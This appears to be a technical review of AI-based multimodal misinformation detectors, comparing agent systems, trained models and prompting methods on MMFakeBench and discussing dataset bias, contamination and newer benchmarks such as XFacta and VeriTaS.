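The item gets whichever label has the highest probability. With fault probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, p(real) is about 0.73, so the label is "real". Cui and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the branches give independent evidence, but if they were independent, p(real) would be the plain product without the cube root, about 0.40, and the label would be "mismatch". The cube root therefore favours "real", which helps offset a weakness of the cascade, where a genuine item must pass every check.

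| Model | Accuracy, MMD-Agent | Accuracy, T2Agent | Cost, MMD-Agent | Cost, T2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 75.3% | $344.40 | $1,637.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 62.9% | $14.30 | $129.40 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.4% | 56.9% | $9.50 | $76.20 |

T2Agent gains about 14 points with each model and costs five to nine times as much. Cui and colleagues don't state whether the cost totals cover the 1,000 items they scored or the whole benchmark. If they cover 1,000 items, T2Agent with GPT-4o costs $1.64 per item. Cui and colleagues also point out that T2Agent with GPT-4o-mini slightly beats MMD-Agent with GPT-4o at less than 40% of the cost. That comparison is a better argument for T2Agent than the 75.3%.

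Most of the gain comes from tree search rather than the extra tools. With GPT-4.1-nano, adding a Google search and an object recogniser to the basic tools raised accuracy from 42.4% to 45.9%. Tree search reached 53.4% with only the basic tools and 56.9% with the extra tools as well.

A good first guess about the fault matters little. When Cui and colleagues chose the starting branch at random, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 56.0% and the average number of rounds rose from 2.28 to 2.40. The benefit seems to come from being able to return to a question and to reject a weak answer.

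For example, in one of their published cases, a caption says that Mitt Romney announced Paul Ryan as his running mate in front of the battleship USS Wisconsin. The model's first answer was "mismatch", but it scored only 0.2, so the search continued. A Google search confirmed the announcement. The next check found no warship in the picture, and the model answered "mismatch" again with a score of 0.8. The label is right, but the evidence is weak because a genuine photograph of the event might also leave out the ship.

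In another case, the caption says that Andy Murray returns the ball to his opponent, but the photograph shows a player holding a trophy. The model treated a tennis victory as consistent with the caption. All three branches passed the item, with scores of 0.8 for both the text and the picture, and T2Agent labelled it real. Extra rounds of checking don't help if the model accepts a shared tennis theme as a match every time.

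### Taking several answers for each check

AgentM3D keeps the cascade and its stopping rule. What it changes is the effort inside each check. A language model picks its words with some randomness, so it can give a different verdict each time it sees the same item. Jiang and colleagues therefore let each check produce five answers and keep the best, a technique called *best-of-N*:

1. A planning model reads the item and decides whether it needs several answers or one will do. On MMFakeBench it asked for several in 69.1% of cases.
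2. The check produces five answers, each with a verdict and its reasoning.
3. A *reward model*, a small model trained to rate the quality of answers, gives each one a score u.
4. For the text and the picture, a critic model adds a score q between 0 and 1. The text critic sees the result of a logic check, and the picture critic sees the output of a forensic detector.

The total score is

s = u + q for the text and picture checks

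s = u for the pairing check

The critic is included because general reward models tend to judge whether an answer is coherent, and a coherent answer can be factually wrong. Suppose the text check examines the report of ninety deaths, and the Wikipedia article on Halvik already records that nobody died. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | u | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, because the article records no deaths | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
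| True, because a severe flood can easily kill ninety people | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| True, because the report reads like real news | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two weaker answers | | | 0.7 and 0.6 |

Without the critic, the second answer would win.

To save time, AgentM3D stops comparing answers when the leader is far enough ahead. It sorts the scores from high to low and calculates the gap between the best one and the average of the next few:

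gap(m) = s₁ − (s₂ + … + s_m) / (m − 1)

It stops at the smallest m for which the gap exceeds a threshold, and picks the best of those m answers. Jiang and colleagues got the best accuracy with a threshold of 0.5. In the example, gap(2) is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, which is too small, but gap(3) is 1.6 − (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6, so the comparison ends with three answers.

As published, this rule has no effect on the verdict, because the answers are already sorted by score and the best of the first m is always the first. It should also save little time, because the procedure scores all five answers before comparing them. Yet Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy changes with the threshold and that the system runs much more slowly without the rule. Their program presumably scores the answers a few at a time, or differs from the description in some other way.

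The gains are modest. With Qwen3-VL-8B, AgentM3D classified 62.0% of 1,000 MMFakeBench items correctly, compared with 59.4% for MMD-Agent and 60.1% for a version of MMD-Agent that gives five answers per check but has no critics. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 58.1%, 55.2% and 57.4%, in the same order. Adding a critic for the pairing check made the results slightly worse. AgentM3D takes somewhat longer per item than MMD-Agent, but much less time than T2Agent.

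Jiang and colleagues also ran T2Agent with the two Qwen models, where it did worse than the fixed cascade, scoring 54.3% with the larger model and 50.1% with the smaller one. Cui and colleagues had found a 14-point advantage for T2Agent with three OpenAI models. The search depends on the model's ability to rate its own reasoning, which small open models may do poorly, but T2Agent greatly helped GPT-4.1-nano, which is also a weak model. In both studies the researchers' own system came first, and each team ran its rival's system itself, so differences in how carefully they set it up could explain part of the disagreement.

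### Which tools are worth having

T2Agent and AgentM3D use existing models without training them. Li and colleagues built MM-VeriAgent by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. It learned by trial and error which tool to call and when to stop.

Candidate tools for the MM-VeriTools toolkit were first compared with GPT-5-mini working without tools. For each of the three checks, the model had to tell 300 MMFakeBench items with the relevant fault from 300 real ones. A tool was included only if it beat that score, either by helping GPT-5-mini or by giving its own verdict.

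| Check | Candidate | Accuracy | In the toolkit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5-mini alone | 63% | |
| | with a tool that picks out names | 71% | Yes |
| | with Wikipedia search | 71% | Yes |
| | with Google search | 75% | Yes |
| | Qwen3-30B, a general model | 69% | Yes |
| | Faking Fake News | 35% | No |
| Picture | GPT-5-mini alone | 66% | |
| | DFFreq | 94% | Yes |
| | DDA | 91% | Yes |
| | MVSS-Net | 86% | Yes |
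| | Qwen3-30B, describing signs of editing | 80% | Yes |
| | UnivFD | 31% | No |
| Pairing | GPT-5-mini alone | 53% | |
| | with CapRL, which describes the picture in words | 92% | Yes |
| | HAMMER | 49% | No |
| | FKA-Owl | 44% | No |

The captioning tool, CapRL, improved results the most, even though GPT-5-mini can take images as input. A written description probably makes small details easier to compare with the caption. Among the text tools, Google search helped most, which is consistent with Wikipedia's weakness on recent events.

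The forensic scores look too high compared with the 52% to 79% that detectors in *DailyBench* scored on recent generators. A likely reason is that MMFakeBench's visual class uses only one generator, Midjourney V6. Half of that class consists of Photoshop edits, and if the 300 sampled items had the same mix, a detector that caught only the AI-generated pictures could not exceed 75%. DFFreq, which is designed to detect AI-generated pictures, scored higher, so it must also be reacting to something in the edited files, such as traces of editing or how the files were saved.

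UnivFD's 31% accuracy is oddly low, since guessing would give about 50% on a balanced test. Reversing all its answers would give 69%, which is better than GPT-5-mini alone. Its labels may have been swapped in this set-up, so the result is weak evidence of how good UnivFD is.

### More tools, worse results

Access to the nine selected tools did not make a model good at using them. The table shows four-class accuracy for models with no training on the task.

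| Model | One prompt, no tools | MMD-Agent's tools | MM-VeriTools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.3% | 41.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.4% | 65.2% | 57.1% |

With the larger toolkit, the small model's accuracy fell below 30%, the score for always answering "real". Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of options, which overwhelms an untrained model. On the simpler real-or-fake question, it had an accuracy of 70.6% and an F1 of 81.0, almost the same as always answering "fake" (70% and 82). Nine tools give nine chances of a suspicious result, and the model seems to have treated nearly everything as suspicious. Its macro-F1 on the four classes still rose slightly, from 25.0 to 26.8, because a single prompt without tools had produced very lopsided labels.

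GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, also did better with MMD-Agent's few tools than with all nine. But MMD-Agent also prescribes the order of the checks, and that fixed order, rather than the smaller number of tools, may be what helps a model with no experience of the task.

### Learning which tool to call

MM-VeriAgent learns in two stages. It first imitates worked examples, in which GPT-5-mini has already used the tools on 8,000 MMFakeBench items. It then practises on 2,000 more items with *reinforcement learning*, which means that it tries each item several times and a program rewards the better attempts. An attempt may use up to three rounds of tool calls. The reward is

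R = 0.3 × verdict + 2 × type + 2 × type × evidence + 0.3 × format

- **Verdict** is 1 if the model correctly calls the item real or fake, otherwise 0.
- **Type** is 1 if it names the right one of the four classes, otherwise 0.
- **Evidence** compares the tool results that the model cites with a reference list. It is the number of results on both lists divided by the number on at least one.
- **Format** is 1 if a program can read the answer.

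The reward formula multiplies evidence by type, so evidence counts only if the type is right. Most of the reward depends on the type, so a correct "fake" verdict with the wrong type earns little.

The model makes four attempts at each item. To compare them, the program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Here are four invented attempts at the Halvik report with ninety deaths.

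| Attempt | Reward | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Textual distortion, with the right evidence | 4.6 | +1.5 |
| Textual distortion, with irrelevant evidence | 2.6 | +0.3 |
| Mismatch | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Real | 0.3 | −1.0 |

Training then makes the steps in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. Over many items, the model should learn that it needs a search to catch a false death toll and doesn't need the forensic tools.

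Running real tools during training would be slow, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini call the tools five times on each training item beforehand and stored the results. This cut the time per attempt from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. The stored results can be reused because each tool's only input is the item itself. The model chooses which tool to call, but it can't write its own search query or follow a link in a result, and an editor would need to do both to trace the figure of ninety to a police list.

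Practice with a reward improved accuracy more than imitating extra examples did. The model got 59.6% of the test items right after imitating 8,000 examples and 59.8% after imitating all 10,000. When it practiced on the last 2,000 instead of imitating them, it reached 70.4%. That was 13 points higher than GPT-5-mini, which had supplied the examples, scored with the same toolkit. Without the evidence term in the reward, accuracy fell to 66.1%.

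Li and colleagues then removed one group of tools at a time.

| Tools removed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 71.5 |
| Picture tools | 67.2% | 67.9 |
| Text tools | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| Pairing tool | 58.3% | 58.6 |

The pairing group, which contains only the tool that describes the picture, mattered most. The four picture tools mattered least, although they scored best in the selection test. Only a tenth of the items have a false picture, which limits how much these tools can affect accuracy, but macro-F1 also fell least without them. A description of the picture may already reveal a good share of MMFakeBench's false pictures, such as one with a face in the Thames.

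It is less clear how much the model gains from choosing its tools. The best tools in the selection test had accuracies of 75% for the text, 94% for the picture and 92% for the pairing. Suppose the fixed cascade used those three tools, each made errors equally often on sound and faulty items, and their errors were independent. The cascade would then correctly label about 65% of real items, 75% of false texts, 71% of false pictures and 65% of mismatches. In MMFakeBench's proportions, that comes to about 68% overall, close to the trained model's 70.4%. The assumptions are generous, since a false text often comes with an unrelated photograph, and real checks tend to fail on the same items. Still, good tools in a sensible order might do nearly as well as a learned choice, but Li and colleagues didn't test that combination.

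### Training a model to answer directly

Training can also replace the step-by-step checks. Ai and colleagues note that multi-step reasoning usually uses more resources each time the system runs, while tuning a model needs more data and computation in advance.

In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained one 13-billion-parameter model on all three types of fault, expecting some skills, such as reading evidence, to carry over from one type to another. Their system searches for the caption and the picture before the model starts, much as CCN does, and the model then gives a verdict and an explanation in one step. One component takes a question about a particular kind of fault and picks out the relevant parts of the picture. It is meant to catch subtle edits, such as a changed facial expression, that a general description of the scene would miss.

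The training material consists of 198,253 items from four datasets, including MMFakeBench and NewsCLIPpings, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o's conclusion disagreed with an item's label, Yan and colleagues added hints based on the label until it reached the right answer. GPT-4o therefore wrote some of the explanations to fit a known label, although 98.5% of the explanations checked manually were coherent and correct.

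TRUST-VL's average accuracy across seven test sets was more than eight points higher than any rival's. Its MMFakeBench result isn't comparable with the four-class scores, because models in that test only had to label each item real or fake. LLaVA-NeXT, a general model in the same test, scored 71.6%, barely above the 70% that a model would get by always answering "fake".

*Thinking as Society* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single seven-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of a simulated crowd. In the crowd, several copies of a model play social media users with different viewpoints, and each judges whether an item is true. The training method, SCPO, gives more weight to items the crowd tends to misjudge. The finished model runs without the crowd, which avoids the overhead of a multi-agent system. Li and colleagues list its four-class accuracy on MMFakeBench as 66.0%, about four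 points below MM-VeriAgent.

### Better instructions

A simpler explanation for many of these gains is that the models were given a clearer description of the task. *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o on 2,000 MMFakeBench items. A short prompt that listed the four labels got 51.3% right. A longer prompt that defined the labels and told the model to examine the text, the picture and the pairing separately got 64.3%. MMD-Agent got 55.8%, although it makes several calls to the model and looks things up on Wikipedia. Adding an instruction to think step by step lowered the longer prompt's score to 63.1%.

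Tan then had GPT-4o write its own instructions. The model labelled a batch of 20 items, a second prompt compared the answers with the correct labels, and the model added short general notes to a notebook. A program regularly tested the notebook on 300 separate items and kept the best version. In one run, the best version came after 160 items and had 22 notes. With the notebook, GPT-4o reached 71.8% with Wikipedia and 69.2% without it.

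Many of the notes explain how the benchmark distinguishes its labels. For the caption "Black Canary is real", about a comic-book heroine, GPT-4o identified her as fictional but answered "mismatch" because of the picture. The resulting rule is to check the caption's facts before considering a mismatch. Another example pairs a caption about Catalyst Mutual Funds with a photograph of a Wall Street sign. With the notebook, the model accepts the sign as a fitting illustration, and the correct label is "real".

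Such rules are useful and easy to apply, but they don't help anyone find out whether ninety people died in Halvik. A model can therefore gain several points on this benchmark by learning its conventions. This probably applies to MM-VeriAgent as well. Its training raised the small model's four-class accuracy from 34.3% to 70.4%, but its real-or-fake accuracy only from 72.8% to 83.2%.

### The scores side by side

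The table gives four-class results on MMFakeBench, most of them from Li and colleagues. The notebook and the detailed prompt are from Tan, AgentM3D is from Jiang and colleagues, and LRQ-FACT, the question-writing system, is from Beigi and colleagues.

| System | Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2Agent | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 75.9 | Tools selected for the benchmark |
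| One prompt | GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 69.0 | None |
| Notebook | GPT-4o | 71.8% | 73.2 | Notes from up to 700 items, 300 more to choose the best |
| LRQ-FACT | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 71.6 | None |
| MM-VeriAgent | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.4% | 71.5 | Trained on 10,000 items |
| One prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 69.5 | None |
| SCPO | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.0% | 66.1 | Trained on the simulated crowd's reasoning |
| MMD-Agent | GPT-5-mini | 65.2% | 65.5 | None |
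| One detailed prompt | GPT-4o | 64.3% | 63.4 | None |
| MMD-Agent | GPT-4V | 62.1% | 61.6 | None |
| AgentM3D | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 62.6 | None |

The rows differ in model, training data and cost, so the ranking doesn't show which method is best. MM-VeriAgent was trained on 10,000 items from the benchmark it was tested on, made by the same recipes as the 1,000 test items. These set sizes match the benchmark's original split, so MM-VeriAgent was probably trained on the set that Liu and colleagues had reserved for testing. T2Agent has the highest published cost of any row. GPT-5.5 is the newest model here, and no one has published a score for T2Agent or a learned policy using it.

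The same system, MMD-Agent with GPT-4o, scored 61.6% in Cui and colleagues' study but 55.8% in Tan's, which used a different sample of items. A score near 70% on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the differences among the five rows from 69.8% to 71.8% could be due to chance.

The cleanest comparisons keep the model fixed. With GPT-4o, T2Agent, the best system that chooses its own checks, scores 11 points higher than a detailed prompt but only 3.5 points higher than the notebook of written advice. It is also much more expensive to run than the prompt.

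Systems that choose their own checks have so far not done better at simply deciding whether to flag a post. Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt told real from fake in 86.7% of cases, compared with 83.2% for MM-VeriAgent and 82% for the tree-search system of Sagar and colleagues. Li and colleagues report the best F1 on this question for MM-VeriAgent, 85.1 against Gemini's 83.2, but the two figures seem to be calculated differently. With two classes, the average of their F1 scores can't be higher than the accuracy. MM-VeriAgent's 85.1 is higher than its accuracy, so it must be the F1 of one class, presumably "fake", while Gemini's 83.2 fits only the average of both.

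## What do the benchmark scores leave out?

T2Agent scored 75.3% on MMFakeBench. Liu and colleagues made the benchmark's items by fixed recipes, and 70% of them are false. An editor has to judge new posts, which won't be made by recipe and will mostly be true. The score indicates how well T2Agent would do on those posts only if T2Agent got that result by checking the items and the items resemble what people post.

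### Guessing from half of the item

A dataset has *single-modality bias* if a system can guess the label from the text alone or the picture alone. Suppose a dataset takes its true flood reports from newspapers and its false ones from a forum where everyone writes in capital letters. A program that only checks whether the text is all in capitals would score 100% without using any information about floods, and a system trained on both the text and the pictures would learn to ignore the pictures.

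Papadopoulos and colleagues, who built VERITE, found this bias in two older test sets. They trained the same kind of small network on the picture alone, on the caption alone, and on both together, using two designs for the combined version. If a test requires both the picture and the caption, the combined network should score higher than the other two.

On VMU-Twitter, a collection of tweets with images, a network given only the images scored 83.7%, while two networks given both images and text scored 80.5% and 79.7%. The image-only network also beat five published detectors that use both, the best of which scored 83.1%. The training data pair more than 16,000 tweets with only 410 images, so a network can learn the images without using the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave a combined network one image with three different captions, it classified all three pairs as true. All these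 scores are slightly too high because earlier teams chose their settings on the test data, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate data, their three networks each lost about three points and ranked in the same order.

COSMOS has the opposite bias. It contains 1,700 image-caption pairs, half of them misleading ones from Snopes and the rest from news outlets. A caption-only network scored 72.6%, while the combined networks scored 66.9% and 61.8%. The caption-only network did better only with training sets whose false captions were written by people or altered by swapping names. With two training sets made by swapping photographs, it scored 50% and the combined networks scored 51% to 53%, all close to chance.

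The researchers examined 200 random COSMOS pairs to find out why. In 48% of them, either the text made a false claim and the picture was only decoration, or the picture was misleading and the caption only repeated what it showed. The decorative picture or repetitive caption adds nothing and may distract a system that examines both text and image.

VERITE leaves these items out. It also reuses each correctly captioned photograph with a false caption, and nearly every true caption with a wrong photograph. A system that sees only the caption can't tell the two copies of a true caption apart, so it could get at most 676 of the 1,000 items right, even if it recognised every false caption. A system that sees only the picture could get at most 662.

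The networks stayed far below those limits. Across eight training mixtures, the caption-only network scored between 33% and 44% on VERITE's three classes, the picture-only network between 33% and 38%, and the combined network between 48% and 52%. The combined network scored highest with every mixture, so the balanced design removed the bias. Some of it came back when Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only true against false captions, because each caption then appears just once. With one training set, the caption-only network scored 64.8% on this test, while the two combined networks scored 64.5% and 58.4%.

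### Measuring the bias item by item

Those comparisons produce one result for a whole dataset. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, tried to measure the bias for each item in Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. An item could lean on its picture, lean on its text, or be balanced. A photograph of an impossibly fat cat leans on the picture, and the sentence "Adolf Hitler comes back to life" on the text. They used three automatic measures and took a majority vote:

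- **Benefit.** A picture-only, a text-only and a combined detector each judge the item. A formula from game theory then divides the credit for right answers between picture and text.
- **Flow.** A vision-language model judges the item, and a program adds up how strongly its answer draws on the picture and on the words.
- **Causal effect.** Software separates the main content of the picture and the text from the rest. It then blanks out parts and calculates whether the answer depends mostly on the picture, mostly on the text, or on the two combined.

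The benefit measure has a weakness that is easy to see in its formula. Let P, T and B be the points that the picture-only, text-only and combined detectors earn. A right answer earns 1 point for a detector with one input and 2 for the combined detector, and a wrong answer earns 0.

credit(picture) = ½ × (P + B − T)

credit(text) = ½ × (T + B − P)

The difference between the two credits is P − T, the picture-only detector's result minus the text-only detector's, so the combined detector doesn't affect the label. An item counts as balanced whenever the picture-only and text-only detectors are both right or both wrong. An item that either the picture or the text could settle alone therefore gets the same label as one that needs both.

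Three people also labelled 300 random items from each dataset. The table shows their labels, followed by the share of items on which each measure matched them.

| | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| People: leans on the picture | 15% | 13% |
| People: balanced | 75% | 74% |
| People: leans on the text | 10% | 13% |
| Agreement of the benefit measure | 71.7% | 48.7% |
| Agreement of the flow measure | 65.7% | 50.3% |
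| Agreement of the causal measure | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| Agreement of the majority vote | 79.3% | 83.3% |

A program that called every item balanced would agree with the human labels on 75% of the Fakeddit items and 74% of the MMFakeBench items. Each of the three measures does worse than that alone. The vote beats that program by about four points on Fakeddit and nine on MMFakeBench, but it depends heavily on the detectors behind it. When Lin and colleagues replaced one detector at a time, the vote's agreement on MMFakeBench fell from 83.3% to between 60.0% and 71.7%. The three measures agreed with one another mostly on balanced items and diverged on the biased ones, which are the ones someone cleaning a dataset would want to find.

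The human labels are more useful than the automatic ones. They suggest that about a quarter of MMFakeBench items depend mainly on either the text or the image. Some of this is harmless, because a textual distortion is by definition a fault in the text, and a system should be able to judge it without the picture. Relying on the text becomes a flaw when the wording reveals the label to a system that hasn't looked anything up.

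### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) ran 3,375 experiments on MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews (AI-generated news with pictures) and VLDBench (disinformation in articles with pictures). They combined five ready-made programs that turn pictures into numbers, five that do the same for text, three ways of joining the two and three simple classifiers, which made 225 detectors per dataset, or 675 in all. Each detector classified items as real or fake, and only its simple final stages were trained on the data.

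Another 1,350 experiments removed the picture or the text from the test items. The main score was *macro-precision*, the average of the precision for real items and for fake items, and guessing scores about 50% on it. It fell by 13.4 points on average without the picture and by 4.8 without the text. The two losses were closer on MMFakeBench (9.6 and 6.6 points) and further apart on MiRAGeNews (21.7 and 6.5).

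Sharma and Patil conclude that visual evidence is harder to replace. That may be true, but the pictures in these datasets could also carry more accidental clues, such as traces of an image generator. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also removed the inputs only after training, so it measures what a finished detector relied on. A detector trained on text alone might have lost less.

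The detectors' remaining performance on half an item is more worrying than the performance they lost. Their average ROC-AUC on MMFakeBench was about 0.77 with the text removed and about 0.72 with the picture removed. Yet most of the benchmark's mismatches pair a genuine caption with a genuine photograph, and neither should look false on its own. Some of the signal in the pictures is legitimate, since a face in the Thames is visibly absurd. The text result is harder to explain legitimately, because these detectors don't look anything up, and a small classifier without a source to consult has little to go on except subject and style.

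The remaining 1,350 experiments trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. The table compares their macro-precision with that of detectors trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result | Result with training on the same dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.3 | 88.3 | 25.1 |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 54.5 | 62.8 | 8.3 |
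| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.6 | 73.2 | 10.6 |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49.3 | 62.8 | 13.6 |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 52.6 | 73.2 | 20.5 |
| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52.0 | 88.3 | 36.3 |

Accuracy fell in every transfer. The drop was smallest on VLDBench, at 8.3 points, because detectors do poorly there even after training on it and their accuracy had little room to fall.

Agents not trained on a dataset can't have absorbed its quirks in this way, but they also do worse on other datasets. Jiang and colleagues tested AgentM3D and its rivals on a second set of 900 items, 300 real and 200 with each type of fault. The items came from Mocheg, Fakeddit's manipulated pictures and VERITE. All the systems in the table used Qwen3-VL-8B, and the figures are four-class accuracy.

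| System | MMFakeBench | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| T2Agent | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4% | 43.3% |
| AgentM3D | 62.0% | 48.1% |

AgentM3D lost 14 points when the test set changed but still ranked first. The single prompt ended up level with a program that always answers "real", which would get 33.3%. The ranking of the four systems stayed the same, so MMFakeBench scores showed fairly well which system was better, but they predicted poorly how often each would be right.

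Some of the drop may come from the labels rather than harder items. If the combined set includes the harmless Fakeddit edits that Liu and colleagues left out of MMFakeBench, a system that doesn't flag them as false loses points for a defensible answer.

### Limits of MMFakeBench itself

Anyone can check how Liu and colleagues built the benchmark, so its features aren't in dispute. Some effects of those features on the scores are known, and others are only plausible.

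| Feature | Effect on scores | Status of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | A system that names a second, real fault loses the point | Inferred |
| Mostly invented falsehoods | Scores are too high for posts that people really write | Partly demonstrated by the drop on the combined set |
| Image generators of 2023 and 2024 | Scores for false pictures are too high for newer fakes | Inferred from tests of detectors on newer generators |
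| Real items from six sources | Wording or subject reveals the label | A clue in the text is demonstrated, its cause is inferred |
| AI-generated pictures only in false items | Traces of generation reveal the label | Demonstrated for detectors, inferred for agents |
| Public rumours and captions | Newer models answer from memory | Inferred |

The first limit is that each item has only one primary label. Li and colleagues note in their task definition that distortions can occur together in principle, but they follow MMFakeBench in using a single label. It would be easy to measure how many points the systems lose this way by scoring the same answers against several labels per item.

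The traces that image generators leave in pictures are the best documented problem. A program that only flagged AI-generated pictures would catch about a third of the false items in the benchmark with no false alarms. DFFreq, the forensic tool that did best in MM-VeriAgent's selection test, comes close to doing this. On a news site, the same rule would wrongly flag the labelled drawing of Halvik's planned flood wall. Tests on DriftBench, which pairs true reports with regenerated photographs, produced this kind of false alarm.

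The sources of the real items give detectors a subtler clue, because the set contains false rumours but no true ones. A system could do well by treating anything that sounds like gossip as false, and it would then put a warning label on a surprising but true story about an actor. Sharma and Patil's result with the picture removed fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since they didn't test which features of the text their detectors had used.

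Even for the rumours that had really circulated, someone other than the person spreading the rumour chose the picture, so these items don't show how a person who wants to deceive combines text and picture.

### Claims a model may already know

The altered encyclopaedia sentences in MMFakeBench have been public since 2018 and the benchmark since 2024. The training data of GPT-5.5 and other 2026 models may therefore include the sentences, the fact-checks or even the labels. Two studies have measured this problem on other benchmarks.

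In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at how much a model knows about a claim before it searches. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. Another model extracted each piece of evidence from that article and from a professional's published article, and a program matched the two lists. If the match was close enough, they counted the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

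Testing only on new claims reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Of 901 claims from the last three months of 2025, between 17% and 29% were potentially contaminated, depending on the model. Many new claims repeat old ones or can be refuted by combining facts that were already public. Contamination raised macro-F1 by up to 11.3 points and could change which model scored highest. No model reached 56% on the claims that were clean for all six.

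These figures are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. The automatic labels were rough, agreeing with two expert annotators on 76% or 82% of a sample of 180 claims, depending on the matching software. Prior knowledge is also not cheating in itself, since a human fact-checker who reads that HAARP caused the Nepal flood also draws on background knowledge. He et al. are right to count such knowledge as contamination for their purpose, which is to test whether a system can find evidence about events that are new to it.

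*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) separates two ways a system can know the outcome too early: the model remembers it from training, or the search returns pages published after the claim. Its example is the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook removed posts about the theory in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021. Only the available evidence had changed between those dates.

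In a test of memory, Qwen3-14B judged 2,554 written claims without any evidence, first with the original names and then with placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy hid this drop because about two thirds of the claims are false, so a model that rejects nearly everything is still right about two thirds of the time. For example, the model was certain that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine, but when the country and the disease were masked, it was equally certain that the claim was false.

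Masking also makes a claim impossible for anyone to verify, so the drop alone would not prove that the model had memorised outcomes. A control helps separate the two explanations, because results moved the other way for a model whose training ended before the events.

Allowing evidence published after the claim raised accuracy on the AVeriTeC benchmark by 6.3 points to 84.4%. Lu and Setiawan attribute only 3.1 of those points to hindsight. The rest arose because they could date only some of the pages, which left many claims with little or no early evidence. On a second benchmark, where few pages were newer than the claims, the gain was negligible.

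Both studies used other benchmarks, so the size of the effect on MMFakeBench is unknown. The false texts in MMFakeBench are the most exposed to it, while the image-caption mismatches are probably the least affected, because the wrong pairings exist only in the datasets.

### Tests on recent posts and claims

*XFacta* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 2,400 posts from X, written between January 2024 and April 2025. BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged the 1,200 false posts. The 1,200 real ones come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and the researchers chose them to resemble the false posts in subject and picture. Unlike an item in MMFakeBench, a false post can have more than one label (altered picture, picture out of context, misleading text).

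The table shows how often several systems were right on the test posts. Half of them are false, so guessing would get 50%.

| System | All posts | Real posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER, trained on NewsCLIPpings | 56.1% | 71.0% | 41.1% |
| HAMMER, trained on DGM4 | 57.2% | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| MMD-Agent with GPT-4o | 68.2% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| LEMMA with GPT-4o | 77.3% | 63.9% | 90.8% |
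| XFacta's own detector with GPT-4o | 88.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

On XFacta, the specialist detectors were not much better than guessing, though they do well on the datasets they were trained on. MMD-Agent did better but labelled more than a third of the real posts fake, and its figures exclude 284 posts for which its answer was ambiguous. Results also depend on the set-up. Ni later reported 74.0% for SNIFFER on the same collection, 18 points higher than in this test.

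The best detector searches the web for the caption, runs a reverse image search, and then reasons in several steps. A smaller test on 240 posts shows why it needs both searches. Without searching, GPT-4o correctly identified 51% of the real posts and 91% of the false ones, because it tended to classify unfamiliar news as false. With a caption search, it identified 97.5% of the real posts but only 77% of the false ones. If a post combines a true report with the wrong photograph, the search confirms the report and the model then accepts the photograph too.

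That test probably overstates how well the search works. The real posts are news from four of the largest outlets in the English-speaking world, and even with the outlets' own pages excluded, dozens of others will have reported the same events, while a resident's post about Halvik has no such coverage to support it. The labels are also more lenient than MMFakeBench's. Some posts from news organisations use a photograph of a different event, which the detector flagged. Xiao and colleagues count those posts as real because nobody meant to mislead, but some of them would be mismatches under Liu and colleagues' definition.

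*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is less likely to go out of date because it adds 1,000 claims every quarter and evaluates systems on the newest batch. The claims come from professional fact-checks in 54 languages, some with images or videos and some with text only. Each claim gets separate scores between −1 and 1, rather than one label, for whether its media are authentic, whether they appear in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether it leaves out something essential. The overall score is the worst of the last three. Authenticity doesn't count towards it, so a labelled AI drawing can pass, which MMFakeBench's visual class doesn't allow for.

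The main measure is the average squared error. A completely reversed verdict, 1 instead of −1, has a squared error of 4. A program that always answers 0, for "not enough information", has a squared error of at most 1. The table shows results for claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the training data of every listed model was collected. Newer models have come out since.

| System | Error from memory | Error with web search | Right verdict with search (true, false or unclear) |
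|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 90.5% |
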